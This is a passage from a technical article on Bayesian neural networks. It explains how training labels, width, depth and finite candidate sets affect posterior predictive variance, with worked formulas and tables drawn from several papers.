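Nor can extra data raise the variance. The posterior after $n$ points is itself a Gaussian process, so it can act as the prior for the next point. If $v_n(x)$ is the variance at $x$ after $n$ points, $c_n(x,x')$ is the posterior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, and the new point lies at $x'$, then

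$$v_{n+1}(x)=v_n(x)-\frac{c_n(x,x')^2}{v_n(x')+\sigma^2}$$

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, set the proof as an exercise.

Neither formula contains the labels, so one can compute the variance at every input before collecting any labels, and choose the training inputs that would reduce it most. The drawback, as with linear models, is that the variance stays the same even when the labels fit the prior badly, which affects whether intervals contain the truth.

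Labels can still affect the variance indirectly, if someone uses them to choose the kernel or the noise variance. Rasmussen and Williams show this with the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\lambda^2)$, where the length-scale $\lambda$ sets how quickly the function varies. They generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and chose the other parameters to make the labels as probable as possible. The estimated noise standard deviation was 0.00005 with a length-scale of 0.3 and 0.89 with a length-scale of 3. The error bars were very different even though the inputs were the same.

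The posterior variance is independent of the labels only if the kernel also converges to a fixed value as the width grows. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) studies priors with dependent weights. Under these priors, the kernel matrix can remain random even at infinite width, and the posterior is then a mixture of Gaussians with one component for each possible kernel matrix. The labels change the probabilities of the components, so they can change the variance, as in the example of two outputs with a shared scale.

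### How many directions the data can teach

The size of the fall depends on how $K$ compares with the noise. Split $K$ into its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $L_i$. Each eigenvector defines a weighted sum of the outputs at the training inputs, $u_i^\top f(X)$, and these sums are uncorrelated under the prior. The prior variance of each sum is its eigenvalue. At the training inputs the posterior covariance is

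$$K-K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K=\sigma^2K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$$

so a direction with prior variance $L$ has posterior variance $\sigma^2L/(L+\sigma^2)$. It keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L+\sigma^2}$$

With noise variance 0.01, a direction with prior variance 1 keeps about 1% of it, and one with prior variance 0.0001 keeps 99%. The second direction was already almost certain, and the noise is too large for the data to reduce its variance much further. The posterior variance of a direction is always below the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the latent variance at a training input cannot exceed it either, however large the prior variance was.

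Adding up the fractions that the data remove gives the effective number of directions learned:

$$\gamma=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{L_i}{L_i+\sigma^2}=\mathrm{tr}\,K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$$

Rasmussen and Williams call $\gamma$ the effective number of parameters. Each term is below 1, so $\gamma$ is less than $n$ even though the network has infinitely many weights. The average posterior variance over the training inputs is $\sigma^2\gamma/n$.

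Repeated measurements at the same input add little to $\gamma$. If all $n$ observations are at one input with prior variance 1, then $K$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $n$, and $\gamma=n/(n+\sigma^2)$, which never reaches 1. More observations further reduce the variance at that input but give no information about any other direction.

A network with a linear activation can learn only as many directions as it has inputs. Zhang and Randrianarisoa give its prior variance as $|x|^2/d$. When the training inputs are uncorrelated and each coordinate has mean square 1, their formulas imply the variance ratio

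$$r(x)=\frac{d\sigma^2}{d\sigma^2+n}$$

which is the same at every $x$. With 10 inputs, 100 training points and noise variance 0.01, the ratio is about 0.001 everywhere, including places far from any data. All the training points inform the same ten slopes, and the slopes fix the function. A nonlinear network has no such limit on the number of directions, so its ratio can vary a great deal from place to place.

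### One observation in a ReLU network

Consider an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, with its weights scaled so that the prior variance at $x$ is $|x|^2$. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give the kernel in closed form. If $t$ is the angle between the two inputs in radians,

$$k(x,x')=|x|\,|x'|\,\kappa(t),\qquad \kappa(t)=\frac{\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t}{\pi}$$

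The function $\kappa$ falls steadily from 1 at angle zero to 0 at 180 degrees. Suppose we make one observation, at an input $x_1$ of length 1, with noise variance 0.01. The matrix $K$ is then the single number 1. At any other input of length 1, at angle $t$ from $x_1$, the posterior variance is

$$1-\frac{\kappa(t)^2}{1.01}$$

The prior variance is 1 at all of these inputs, so this is also the variance ratio.

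| Angle from the observed input | Kernel value | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.04 |
| 45° | 0.755 | 0.44 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.90 |
| 135° | 0.048 | 0.998 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

A ReLU hidden unit is active at an input if its weighted sum there is positive, and the outputs at two inputs are correlated only through units active at both. Of the units active at $x_1$, three quarters are also active at an input 45 degrees away, half at 90 degrees and none at 180 degrees. The observation therefore gives less information at larger angles, and none about the opposite input. With a linear activation, the kernel would be $\cos t$, so the variance would stay at 1 at 90 degrees. It would fall to 0.01 at 180 degrees because $f(-x)=-f(x)$.

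A second observation is most informative where the first left the most uncertainty. If the second input is 45 degrees from $x_1$, the eigenvalues of $K$ are 1.755 and 0.245, and $\gamma$ is 1.96, so the data determine nearly two directions. If it is 5 degrees away, the eigenvalues are 1.996 and 0.0037, and $\gamma$ is 1.27. The small eigenvalue there corresponds to the difference between the two outputs, whose prior variance is smaller than the noise variance.

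### Low ratios far from the data

So far all the inputs have had length 1. Now keep the direction of $x_1$ and move outward to $cx_1$, for any positive $c$. The prior variance there is $c^2$ and the kernel value with $x_1$ is $c$, so the posterior variance is

$$c^2-\frac{c^2}{1.01}\approx0.0099\,c^2$$

The ratio of posterior to prior variance is 0.0099 at every distance. The posterior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, from 0.0099 at $x_1$ to 0.99 ten times as far away and 99 a hundred times as far away, where the standard deviation is about 10. This happens because a ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$, so measuring the function at one point measures its slope along the whole ray. An error in that slope causes a prediction error that grows in proportion to the distance.

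The same holds for any number of observations. Multiplying $x$ by $c$ multiplies both terms of the variance formula by $c^2$, so the ratio depends only on the direction of $x$. A low ratio therefore does not mean that $x$ is close to the data. With the single observation at $x_1$, the input $1000\,x_1$ is 999 units away and has a ratio of 0.01, while $-0.01\,x_1$ is about one unit away and has a ratio of 1.

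Rasmussen and Williams point out that under the squared exponential kernel, the variance returns to its prior value far from the data, as people often expect, because the covariance depends only on the distance between inputs. With a length-scale of 1 and the same observation, the ratio of posterior to prior variance at $4x_1$ would already be 0.9999.

Biases in the hidden layer weaken the effect in the ReLU network but do not remove it. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. If the biases have the same prior variance as the other hidden weights, the angle between the hidden units' input vectors at $x_1$ and $cx_1$ grows with $c$ but stays below 45 degrees. The ratio of posterior to prior variance therefore rises from 0.005 at $x_1$ towards 0.43.

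Lee and colleagues found that the predictive uncertainty of NNGPs correlated strongly with prediction error on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. To save computation, their method rescales all inputs to the same length, which gives every input the same prior variance. The variance and the variance ratio therefore rank the inputs identically. When inputs have different lengths, the rankings can differ. Along the ray, for example, the ratio stays constant while the variance grows without limit.

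## How can the training labels change the variance at finite width?

In a network of finite width, the prior covariance depends on the hidden weights, and the labels make some settings of those weights more probable than others. If the labels are larger than the prior predicts, settings that give large outputs become more probable, and the variance can rise at inputs that the data leave undetermined. Labels smaller than the prior predicts lower the variance there. An exact formula gives the size of the effect in networks with linear activations. For nonlinear networks, much of the evidence comes from approximations that researchers have checked by sampling.

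### How the labels reweight the kernels

Given its hidden weights $U$, the network's output is Gaussian, as before. If the output weights have prior variance $1/p$, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs is

$$K_U(x,x')=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p\phi(u_j^\top x)\,\phi(u_j^\top x')$$

The prior of the whole network is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each kernel that the hidden weights can produce. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each component by the density it gives to the observed labels. Writing $K_U$ also for the matrix of kernel values at the training inputs, the logarithm of this density is, up to a constant,

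$$-\tfrac12\log\det(K_U+\sigma^2I)-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K_U+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

The first term favours small kernels. The second favours kernels large enough to account for the labels.

Suppose that there is no noise and that the kernels differ only by an overall factor $q$, so that $K_U=qK$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the infinitely wide network. The expression then becomes, again up to a constant,

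$$-\frac n2\Big(\log q+\frac vq\Big),\qquad v=\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}$$

which is largest at $q=v$. The number $v$ is the average squared size of the labels, after rescaling and decorrelating them as $K$ prescribes. It averages 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, and multiplying every label by 3 multiplies it by 9.

In the earlier example of two outputs with a shared scale, $q$ had only two possible values. In a network, $q$ can take any positive value, but its prior concentrates around 1 as the width grows. How far the labels can move $q$ depends on the number of training points relative to the width.

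### An exact solution for linear networks

Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, solved the problem exactly for networks with linear activations, Gaussian weights and one output. Their formulas hold for any depth, any layer widths and any dataset with fewer training points than input dimensions ($n<d$). They let the noise go to zero, so the posterior contains only functions that fit every label.

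Such a network computes $f(x)=\theta^\top x$, where the vector $\theta$ is a product of the weight matrices. The labels determine the part of $\theta$ that lies in the span of the training inputs. It equals $\theta_*$, the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the shortest vector that fits all the labels. The other part, $\theta_\perp$, is perpendicular to every training input. All its directions remain equally probable after training, so the labels can only affect its length. If $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside the span, the posterior variance is

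$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)=\frac{|x_\perp|^2}{d-n}\;\mathbb{E}\big[|\theta_\perp|^2\mid D\big]$$

For an input inside the span, $x_\perp=0$ and the variance is zero.

In ordinary linear regression with independent Gaussian coefficients, the two parts of $\theta$ are independent, so $\theta_\perp$ keeps its prior distribution. With a hidden layer, they are still uncorrelated, but they share a random scale. A large $\theta_*$ is evidence that this scale, and therefore $\theta_\perp$, is large.

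With one hidden layer the calculation takes a few lines. Here $\theta=\sum_jw_ju_j$, and we give the first-layer weights variance $1/d$ and the output weights variance $1/p$. In a linear network it is easier to condition on the output weights than on the hidden ones. Given the output weights, the coordinates of $\theta$ are independent Gaussians with variance $q/d$, where $q=\sum_jw_j^2$. Under the prior, $pq$ has a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, so $q$ has mean 1 and variance $2/p$. The squared length of $\theta_*$ divided by $n/d$ is the same $v$ as before, and the log posterior density of $q$ is, up to a constant,

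$$\Big(\frac p2-1\Big)\log q-\frac{pq}2-\frac n2\log q-\frac{nv}{2q}$$

The first two terms come from the prior and the last two from the labels. Now let $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow with fixed ratios, and write $a=n/p$. The posterior of $q$ concentrates at the maximum of this expression, where

$$q^2-(1-a)\,q-av=0$$

The positive root is

$$r=\frac{(1-a)+\sqrt{(1-a)^2+4av}}{2}$$

In a direction perpendicular to the training inputs, the prior variance is $|x_\perp|^2/d$ and the posterior variance is $r$ times that. Theorem 3.4 of Hanin and Zlokapa covers any fixed number of hidden layers, and for one layer it gives the same root. The theorem also shows that the posterior predictive distribution becomes Gaussian in this limit. The mixture over scales reduces to a single scale, which depends on the labels.

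| Training points per hidden unit, $n/p$ | $r$ if $v=1/4$ | $r$ if $v=1$ | $r$ if $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1 | 3.26 |

As $n/p$ goes to zero, $r$ goes to 1 whatever the labels are. This is the fixed-kernel limit. As $n/p$ grows, $r$ approaches $v$, and the scale of the prior stops mattering.

The limit is already a good guide for small networks. In the exact solution, the ratio in unseen directions is the posterior mean of $q$. For one hidden layer this is

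$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid D]=\sqrt{av}\;\frac{B_{m+1}(\sqrt{npv})}{B_m(\sqrt{npv})},\qquad m=\frac{p-n}{2}$$

where $B_m$ is the modified Bessel function of the second kind, a standard special function. With ten hidden units and ten training points, it gives 0.55, 1.05 and 2.05 for $v=1/4$, 1 and 4, where the limit gives 0.5, 1 and 2.

The labels can move $q$ to 2 even though its prior is concentrated around 1. With 100 hidden units, 100 training points and $v=4$, moving $q$ from 1 to 2 lowers the prior density by a factor of roughly $e^{15}$ but raises the density of the labels by a factor of roughly $e^{65}$. With 10,000 hidden units and the same labels, this move would lower the prior density by a factor of about $e^{1534}$, so $q$ would only reach 1.03.

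### When the whole ratio exceeds 1

Most inputs lie partly inside the span of the training inputs and partly outside it. For a typical input, one whose direction is random relative to the training inputs, a fraction $n/d$ of its squared length lies inside, where the variance falls to zero. The ratio of posterior to prior variance is therefore

$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\,r$$

Suppose there are half as many training points as input dimensions, and as many training points as hidden units. If $v=1$, the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying all the labels by 3 raises $v$ to 9, $r$ to 3 and the ratio to 1.5. The network then fits every training label exactly but is more uncertain at a typical new input than it was before training.

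The wider the network, the larger the labels must be for the ratio to exceed 1. With $n/d=1/2$, this happens only if $r>2$, which requires $v>2(1+a)/a$. The threshold for $v$ is 4 with one training point per hidden unit and 22 with one training point per ten hidden units.

Labels generated by the model rarely come near these values. On average over such datasets, the posterior variance in unseen directions equals the prior variance, as in the two-output example. In the proportional limit, $v$ tends to 1 for such datasets, so $r$ is close to 1 for nearly all of them. If $r$ is far from 1 in a large network, then the prior's scale was wrong for the labels.

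Label noise can also raise $v$, because this posterior is derived for noiseless labels. Suppose the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the labels are a linear function of variance 1 plus noise of variance $s^2$. On average, $v$ is then about $1+s^2/(1-n/d)$. With $n/d=0.9$, noise of variance 0.3 raises $v$ from 1 to 4. Fitting the noise makes the interpolant longer, and under this posterior a longer interpolant is evidence of a larger function.

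### Depth strengthens the effect

With $L$ hidden layers of width $p$ and the same weight scaling, the prior variance is still $|x|^2/d$, but each layer contributes a random factor to the scale. Hanin and Zlokapa's theorem then gives a ratio of $(1+z)^L$ in unseen directions, where $z$ solves

$$\Big(1+\frac za\Big)(1+z)^L=v$$

This simplifies to $v^{L/(L+1)}$ when $n=p$. With $v=4$, the ratio is 2 for one hidden layer, 2.8 for three and 3.5 for nine. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, the ratio becomes $v$.

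When the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of training points, the ratio depends on the architecture only through $Ln/p$, which the paper calls the effective posterior depth. With $v=4$, 1,000 units per layer and 100 training points, the ratio is 1.23 for one hidden layer and about 2.2 for ten. A deeper network has a less concentrated prior on the scale, so the same labels change the scale more.

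Another way to let the labels set the scale is to choose the prior weight variance that makes them most probable. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that this leads to the same limiting posterior at every depth and width, with variance $v|x_\perp|^2/d$. In unseen directions, the ratio of posterior to prior variance is exactly 1 when computed with the tuned prior and $v$ when computed with the original prior. A published ratio can therefore hide the whole effect of the labels if it uses a prior tuned on the same data.

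### Random variances and Student-t processes

The scale can remain uncertain at infinite width if the prior makes it random. In *Student-t processes as infinite-width limits of posterior Bayesian neural networks*, Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025) put an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of the last layer's weights and of the noise. They prove that the posterior then converges to a Student-t process, which is a Gaussian process with a random overall scale, and they bound the rate of convergence.

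A standard calculation shows how the labels enter. Let both variances be proportional to one unknown $s$ with prior mean 1, and let $g>2$ be the degrees of freedom of the Student-t process, where smaller values mean a more uncertain scale. The posterior variance is then the fixed-kernel variance multiplied by

$$\frac{g-2+Q}{g-2+n},\qquad Q=y^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance when $s=1$. The prior on the scale counts as much as $g-2$ observations.

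When $g=6$ and $n=16$, the factor is $(4+Q)/20$, which equals 1 at the prior mean, $Q=16$. For an input with a fixed-kernel ratio of 0.8, labels that give $Q=36$ double the ratio to 1.6, and labels that give $Q=6$ halve it to 0.4.

In the linear network, the prior on the scale gets stronger as the width grows, so the labels' scale has almost no effect on the variance when the network is very wide, whereas it always affects the variance of a Student-t process with fixed $g$. The network's prior is also not exactly a Student-t process, because $q$ has a gamma prior rather than an inverse-gamma one.

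### When the labels change the shape of the kernel

So far the labels have changed only one overall factor, but under the dependent-weight priors mentioned earlier, they can also change the relative size of the covariances. These priors multiply all the weights leaving a hidden unit by a shared random factor. If these factors are heavy-tailed, a few units can dominate the output even when there are infinitely many. The limiting kernel then includes a random sum of contributions from individual units, so its shape varies between draws.

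*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* proves that the labels reweight these kernels. The proof takes the layers to infinite width one after another and requires the random kernel matrix to be invertible with probability 1.

Labels of the same size can lead to different variances if their patterns differ. Suppose the outputs at three inputs each have variance 1, and are either independent or have every pair correlated at 0.9, with equal prior probability. We observe the first two without noise. If both are 1, the correlated kernel has posterior probability 79%, and the variance of the third output falls to 0.48. If they are 1 and −1, the correlated kernel is almost ruled out and the variance stays at 1.00.

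### Rescaled kernels in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, $K_U$ varies in shape as well as scale, and its exact distribution is intractable. For one hidden layer, *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) used an approximate Gaussian equivalence to argue that, in the proportional limit, the posterior is that of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the infinite-width kernel multiplied by a single number that depends on the labels.

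Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. In a linear network, the random kernel at each layer has a Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared distribution. Consequently each layer multiplies the variance of any fixed combination of outputs by an independent chi-squared factor. They assume that the kernels of a nonlinear network fluctuate in approximately the same way. The kernel then becomes $q_1q_2\cdots q_LK$, and the posterior concentrates on the factors that minimise

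$$\sum_{\ell=1}^L(q_\ell-\log q_\ell)+\frac1p\log\det\Big(I+\frac{q_1\cdots q_L}{\sigma^2}K\Big)+\frac1p\,y^\top\big(\sigma^2I+q_1\cdots q_LK\big)^{-1}y$$

The first sum penalizes moving the factors away from 1, and the other two terms measure the fit to the labels. With one hidden layer and no noise, the minimum satisfies the same quadratic equation as in the linear network, except that $K$ is now the nonlinear kernel. The posterior variance is then $r$ times the fixed-kernel variance at every input. For example, if $r=2$, a fixed-kernel ratio of 0.9 becomes 1.8.

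With noise, rescaling the kernel changes the posterior variance by the largest factor where the data are least informative. If the noise variance is 0.01, doubling the kernel raises the posterior variance from 0.0099 to 0.00995 in a direction at the training inputs whose original prior variance is 1. In a direction whose original prior variance is 0.0001, it raises the posterior variance from 0.000099 to 0.000196, nearly twice the original prior variance.

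Rescaling also affects prediction error. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an example in which the finite network predicts better than the infinite-width one only when $y^\top K^{-1}y<n$, that is, when $v<1$. This condition held only for networks with fewer than three hidden layers. When there is no noise, multiplying the kernel by a constant leaves the posterior mean unchanged, so the average squared error of networks drawn from the posterior can improve only if their variance falls. The variance falls when $r<1$, which is equivalent to $v<1$.

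#### Checks by sampling

Baglioni and colleagues compared their approximation with networks sampled from the posterior, mostly with 200 units per layer. The tasks were separating two classes of MNIST digits, separating cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and learning a linear function of random inputs. They used two kinds of sampler and networks with up to about ten hidden layers. On average, the approximation accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the finite networks and the infinite-width prediction. They compared training and test error, which add the predictive variance to the squared error of the mean, so the comparison tests the variance only indirectly.

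They also checked the assumption about the prior directly by measuring how improbable large changes of scale are. Networks with error-function activations matched the prediction closely, although large scales were slightly less probable than predicted. In ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers, both increases and decreases in scale were more probable than predicted. Labels may therefore change the scale of a deep ReLU network more than the approximation implies.

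The approximation fails when the network is deep and the training set is large relative to the width. With 2.5 training points per hidden unit, ReLU networks trained on random inputs deviated from the approximation beyond three hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, with the same ratio of training points to hidden units and less noise, the sampled training and test errors dropped sharply from six layers on, while the theory predicted a smooth curve. The drop became more pronounced in larger networks with the same ratio, so small network size does not explain it. Four different samplers produced the same drop.

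These runs also show that sampling can mislead when used as the check. Before the drop, the sampler could stay on a plateau for up to millions of updates and appear to have converged. Stopping there would have meant measuring the error and variance of the wrong distribution.

#### A ratio that rises while the variance falls

Some researchers scale the output weights so that the prior variance of the output is proportional to $1/p$, which is called the mean-field parametrisation. Baglioni and colleagues find that networks scaled this way generalise better mainly because their predictive variance shrinks with width, while the mean changes little.

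Judging by the variance ratio would lead to the opposite conclusion. In the noise-free one-layer formula, dividing the prior variance by $p$ multiplies $v$ by $p$. Suppose $n=p$ and the usual scaling gives $v=1$. With 100 hidden units, the prior variance at an unseen direction is 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the posterior variance is 0.1. With 10,000 hidden units, the prior variance is 0.0001, the ratio is 100 and the posterior variance is 0.01. The ratio rises tenfold because the prior variance falls by a factor of 100 and the posterior variance by a factor of only 10.

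### What mathematicians have proved for nonlinear networks

Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, derive part of this picture rigorously. They study deep networks with "shaped" activations, which they make closer to linear as the network grows so that the signal does not degenerate over many layers. For small $Ln/p$ and no noise, they find that the labels leave the posterior mean unchanged and multiply the variance in unseen directions of feature space by about

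$$1+(v-1)\frac{Ln}{p}$$

Here $v$ is computed with the kernel of the raw inputs. With $Ln/p=0.1$, the factor is about 1.3 for $v=4$ and 0.93 for $v=1/4$. Hanin and Zlokapa's formula for linear networks has the same first-order expansion.

The proof first lets width and depth go to infinity together with the dataset fixed, and shows that the network's kernel then follows a stochastic differential equation. It then lets the number of training points grow. Hanin and Jiang expect the same answer when width, depth and the number of training points grow at once, but they do not prove it. The formula is also only a first-order approximation.

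Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, keep the dataset fixed and use large-deviation theory, which measures how fast the probability of a rare event falls as the width grows. They divide the network's output by $\sqrt p$ and raise the likelihood to the power $p$, so that the evidence in the labels grows as fast as the prior's resistance to an unusual kernel. They prove that the posterior then concentrates on the kernel that minimises

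$$I(K)+\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+I)^{-1}y$$

where $I(K)$ is the cost of the kernel under the prior and the $I$ inside the brackets is the identity matrix. If any label is non-zero, the selected kernel differs from the infinite-width one. Their numerical tests used networks with one hidden layer.

This result is about a different posterior from the usual one, and small labels affect it differently. The objective has no log-determinant term, so nothing in the fit to the labels favours a smaller kernel. For a linear network with one hidden layer, one training point and prior variance 1, a label of 2 raises the scale from 1 to 1.90, and a label of 0.5 still raises it to 1.06. Dividing the output by $\sqrt p$ reduces its prior standard deviation to $1/\sqrt p$, so in a wide enough network any fixed non-zero label is many prior standard deviations from zero.

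## What did an exactly solvable ReLU network show?

Fisher and Marzouk calculated the posterior predictive distribution of a ReLU network exactly. In every example they displayed, it was narrower than the prior predictive distribution, though it often still had several separate peaks. The calculation is exact because the hidden weights can take only finitely many values, but that restriction can itself make the variance fall.

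### Hidden weights from a finite list

The ordinary posterior is hard to compute because it requires averaging over all possible hidden weights. Fisher and Marzouk avoid this difficulty by allowing only $J$ settings of those weights, $U_1,\dots,U_J$, with prior probabilities $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_J$. The output weights keep their Gaussian prior with variance $1/p$. Each candidate $U_j$ fixes the hidden values at every input, so the rest of the model is a linear regression on $p$ known features. The method works at any depth, since a candidate can specify the weights of several hidden layers.

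Let $k_j(x,x')$ be the kernel that candidate $U_j$ produces and $K_j$ its matrix of values at the training inputs. Given $U_j$ and the data, $f(x)$ is Gaussian with mean

$$m_j(x)=k_j(x,X)(K_j+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

Its variance $s_j(x)$ follows the formula for the infinitely wide network, with the candidate's kernel in place of the limiting one. Fisher and Marzouk write it in an equivalent form,

$$s_j(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\,\phi_j(x)^\top\Big(\frac1p\Phi_j\Phi_j^\top+\sigma^2I\Big)^{-1}\phi_j(x)$$

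where $\phi_j(x)$ contains the $p$ hidden values at $x$ and the columns of $\Phi_j$ contain those at the training inputs. Their published formula has an extra $\sigma^2$ because it describes a new noisy label.

The data also change the probability of each candidate. By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is

$$\pi_j=\frac{\rho_j\,\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,K_j+\sigma^2I)}{\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,K_k+\sigma^2I)}$$

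where $\mathcal N(y;0,C)$ is the density at $y$ of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C$. This density is the candidate's marginal likelihood, the density it gives to the observed labels after averaging over the output weights. The posterior predictive distribution is then a mixture of $J$ Gaussians with probabilities $\pi_j$.

The calculation takes $J$ linear regressions and no random-walk sampling, so there is no risk of mistaking an unconverged sampler for a converged one. For yes-or-no labels, the average over output weights has no closed form, so Fisher and Marzouk approximate it.

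Small differences in fit have a large effect on the probabilities. If two candidates start out equally probable and their log marginal likelihoods differ by 4.6, the one with the higher likelihood gets 99% of their combined probability. With 100 training points, a difference of 0.046 per point is enough. With 1,000 points, the same difference per point gives odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1.

### Variance within components and disagreement between them

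Let $\bar m(x)=\sum_j\pi_jm_j(x)$ be the mean of the whole mixture. The earlier split of the posterior variance by hidden weights then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)=\sum_j\pi_j\,s_j(x)+\sum_j\pi_j\big(m_j(x)-\bar m(x)\big)^2$$

The first sum is the average variance within the components, and the second measures how much their means disagree.

As before, the data cannot raise the variance within any component. The average of these variances could still rise if probability moved to candidates with a larger prior variance, but this matters mainly in narrow networks. Disagreement between candidates starts at zero and can grow because each extrapolates differently from the labels.

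Suppose that two candidates each have prior variance 1 at some input, and that the data reduce this to 0.2 within each component. If they remain equally probable and their means are 0.5 and −0.5, the disagreement is 0.25 and the total variance is 0.45. If the means are 1 and −1, the disagreement is 1 and the total is 1.2, more than before training. The totals for less even probabilities are lower:

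| Posterior probabilities | Variance if the means are ±0.5 | Variance if the means are ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

If the two candidates are equally probable, the total predictive variance rises when their posterior means are beyond ±0.89. This threshold is one standard deviation of a candidate's posterior mean across datasets whose labels came from that candidate's own model. The corresponding variance is 0.8, the amount by which the candidate's predictive variance fell. The means therefore do not have to be extreme for the total to rise, but the two candidates have to be about equally plausible and predict opposite things.

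This example also shows that a distribution can have two peaks and still be much narrower than the prior. Two equally probable Gaussians with the same variance form separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Here the standard deviation is 0.45, so means of ±0.5 are just far enough apart. The resulting distribution has less than half the prior variance, and the density dips by only about 4% between its peaks. With means of ±1, the density between the peaks drops to about 16% of their height.

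### The experiments

Fisher and Marzouk used networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. They drew $J=200{,}000$ candidates, sampling each hidden weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $c/d$, where $c$ is a constant. All candidates had the same prior probability. The inputs had independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the labels had variance 1 and the noise variance was 0.01. The input dimension $d$ was 10, 100 or 1,000, and $n$ and $p$ each ranged from $d/2$ to $2d$. The paper does not specify the function used to generate the labels.

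All these networks were overparameterised. The smallest network with 10 inputs had 55 weights and was trained on at most 20 points, and the largest with 1,000 inputs had just over two million weights. The output weights alone outnumber the training points only when $p>n$, and whether they did mattered more than the total number of weights.

Fisher and Marzouk plot predictive distributions for selected combinations of $n$ and $p$ at a few test inputs, with $d=100$ and $d=1{,}000$. They report that each posterior predictive distribution had a smaller variance than the prior one. In most of these cases, several candidates contributed and the distribution had several peaks.

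For the full range of sizes, they counted the candidates with a posterior probability above one in a million. Each candidate's prior probability was five in a million, so a candidate counted if it kept more than a fifth of that. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates met this condition at some combinations of $n$ and $p$, so the data hardly distinguished between them. With more inputs and $n$ close to $p$, often only one candidate did, and the predictive distribution had a single peak. Reducing the noise variance to 0.0001 did not change the counts.

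The predictive variance tended to be larger when more candidates remained. Fisher and Marzouk call this relationship loose and attribute it to components with similar variances but different means. In the formula above, disagreement accounts for most of the difference in variance between these cases.

### Why one candidate can take over

Fisher and Marzouk attribute the pattern to how easily a candidate can fit the labels. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the output weights can fit the labels with almost any hidden layer, so many candidates have a high marginal likelihood. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, they argue, no candidate fits well and many are about equally bad. Near $n=p$, one or a few do much better than the rest. The spread of the log marginal likelihood per training point was largest there. They link this to double descent, in which prediction error tends to peak when the number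 of fitted parameters is close to the number of training points.

Their explanation for large $n$ is hard to reconcile with the formula for $\pi_j$. If a candidate's features cannot fit the labels exactly, its log marginal likelihood includes a penalty of at least the sum of squared residuals divided by $2\sigma^2$. For example, if there are 150 training points, the labels have variance 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, a candidate that leaves 51% of the label variance unexplained has a minimum penalty 75 larger than one that leaves 50%. That difference corresponds to a factor of $e^{75}$ in probability. Unless the other terms offset it, many candidates can share the probability only if they fit almost equally badly.

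When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the disagreement term is close to zero. The remaining variance is within a single component and cannot exceed that component's prior variance. Variance is then nearly certain to fall whatever the labels are, so a fall is little evidence about a network with a continuous prior.

The linear network from the previous section shows how much this can matter, because its exact posterior under a continuous prior is known. Without noise and in the limit of large sizes, its variance ratio in directions perpendicular to the training inputs was $r$. We now condition on the hidden weights, as in the finite mixture, and assume that $n\le p$.

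In such a direction, the vector of hidden values is independent of the hidden values at the training inputs. On average, a fraction $n/p$ of its squared length therefore lies in the space that the training points span, where the labels determine the output weights. The rest lies outside it, where the output weights keep their prior distribution. The variance within a component thus falls to a fraction $1-n/p$ of the prior variance, and disagreement between hidden layers must supply the remainder:

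$$r=\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\Big(r-1+\frac np\Big)$$

If the labels have the size that the prior predicts, $r=1$ and the disagreement is exactly $n/p$. With half as many training points as hidden units, the disagreement and the variance within components are each 0.5. When $n=p$, the variance within components is zero and all the predictive variance is disagreement. Anyone who kept only one hidden layer would conclude that the variance had fallen to zero, although the exact posterior variance had not fallen.

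The calculation does not carry over exactly to ReLU networks, because their hidden values at a new input are correlated with those at the training inputs. But it does show that a short list of candidates is most likely to underestimate the variance near $n=p$, where Fisher and Marzouk often found only one candidate left. They too call the single peaks there an artifact of drawing the candidates independently from a Gaussian. When they constructed hidden weights to fit the labels well, they found several peaks even at $n=p$.

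### How long would the list have to be?

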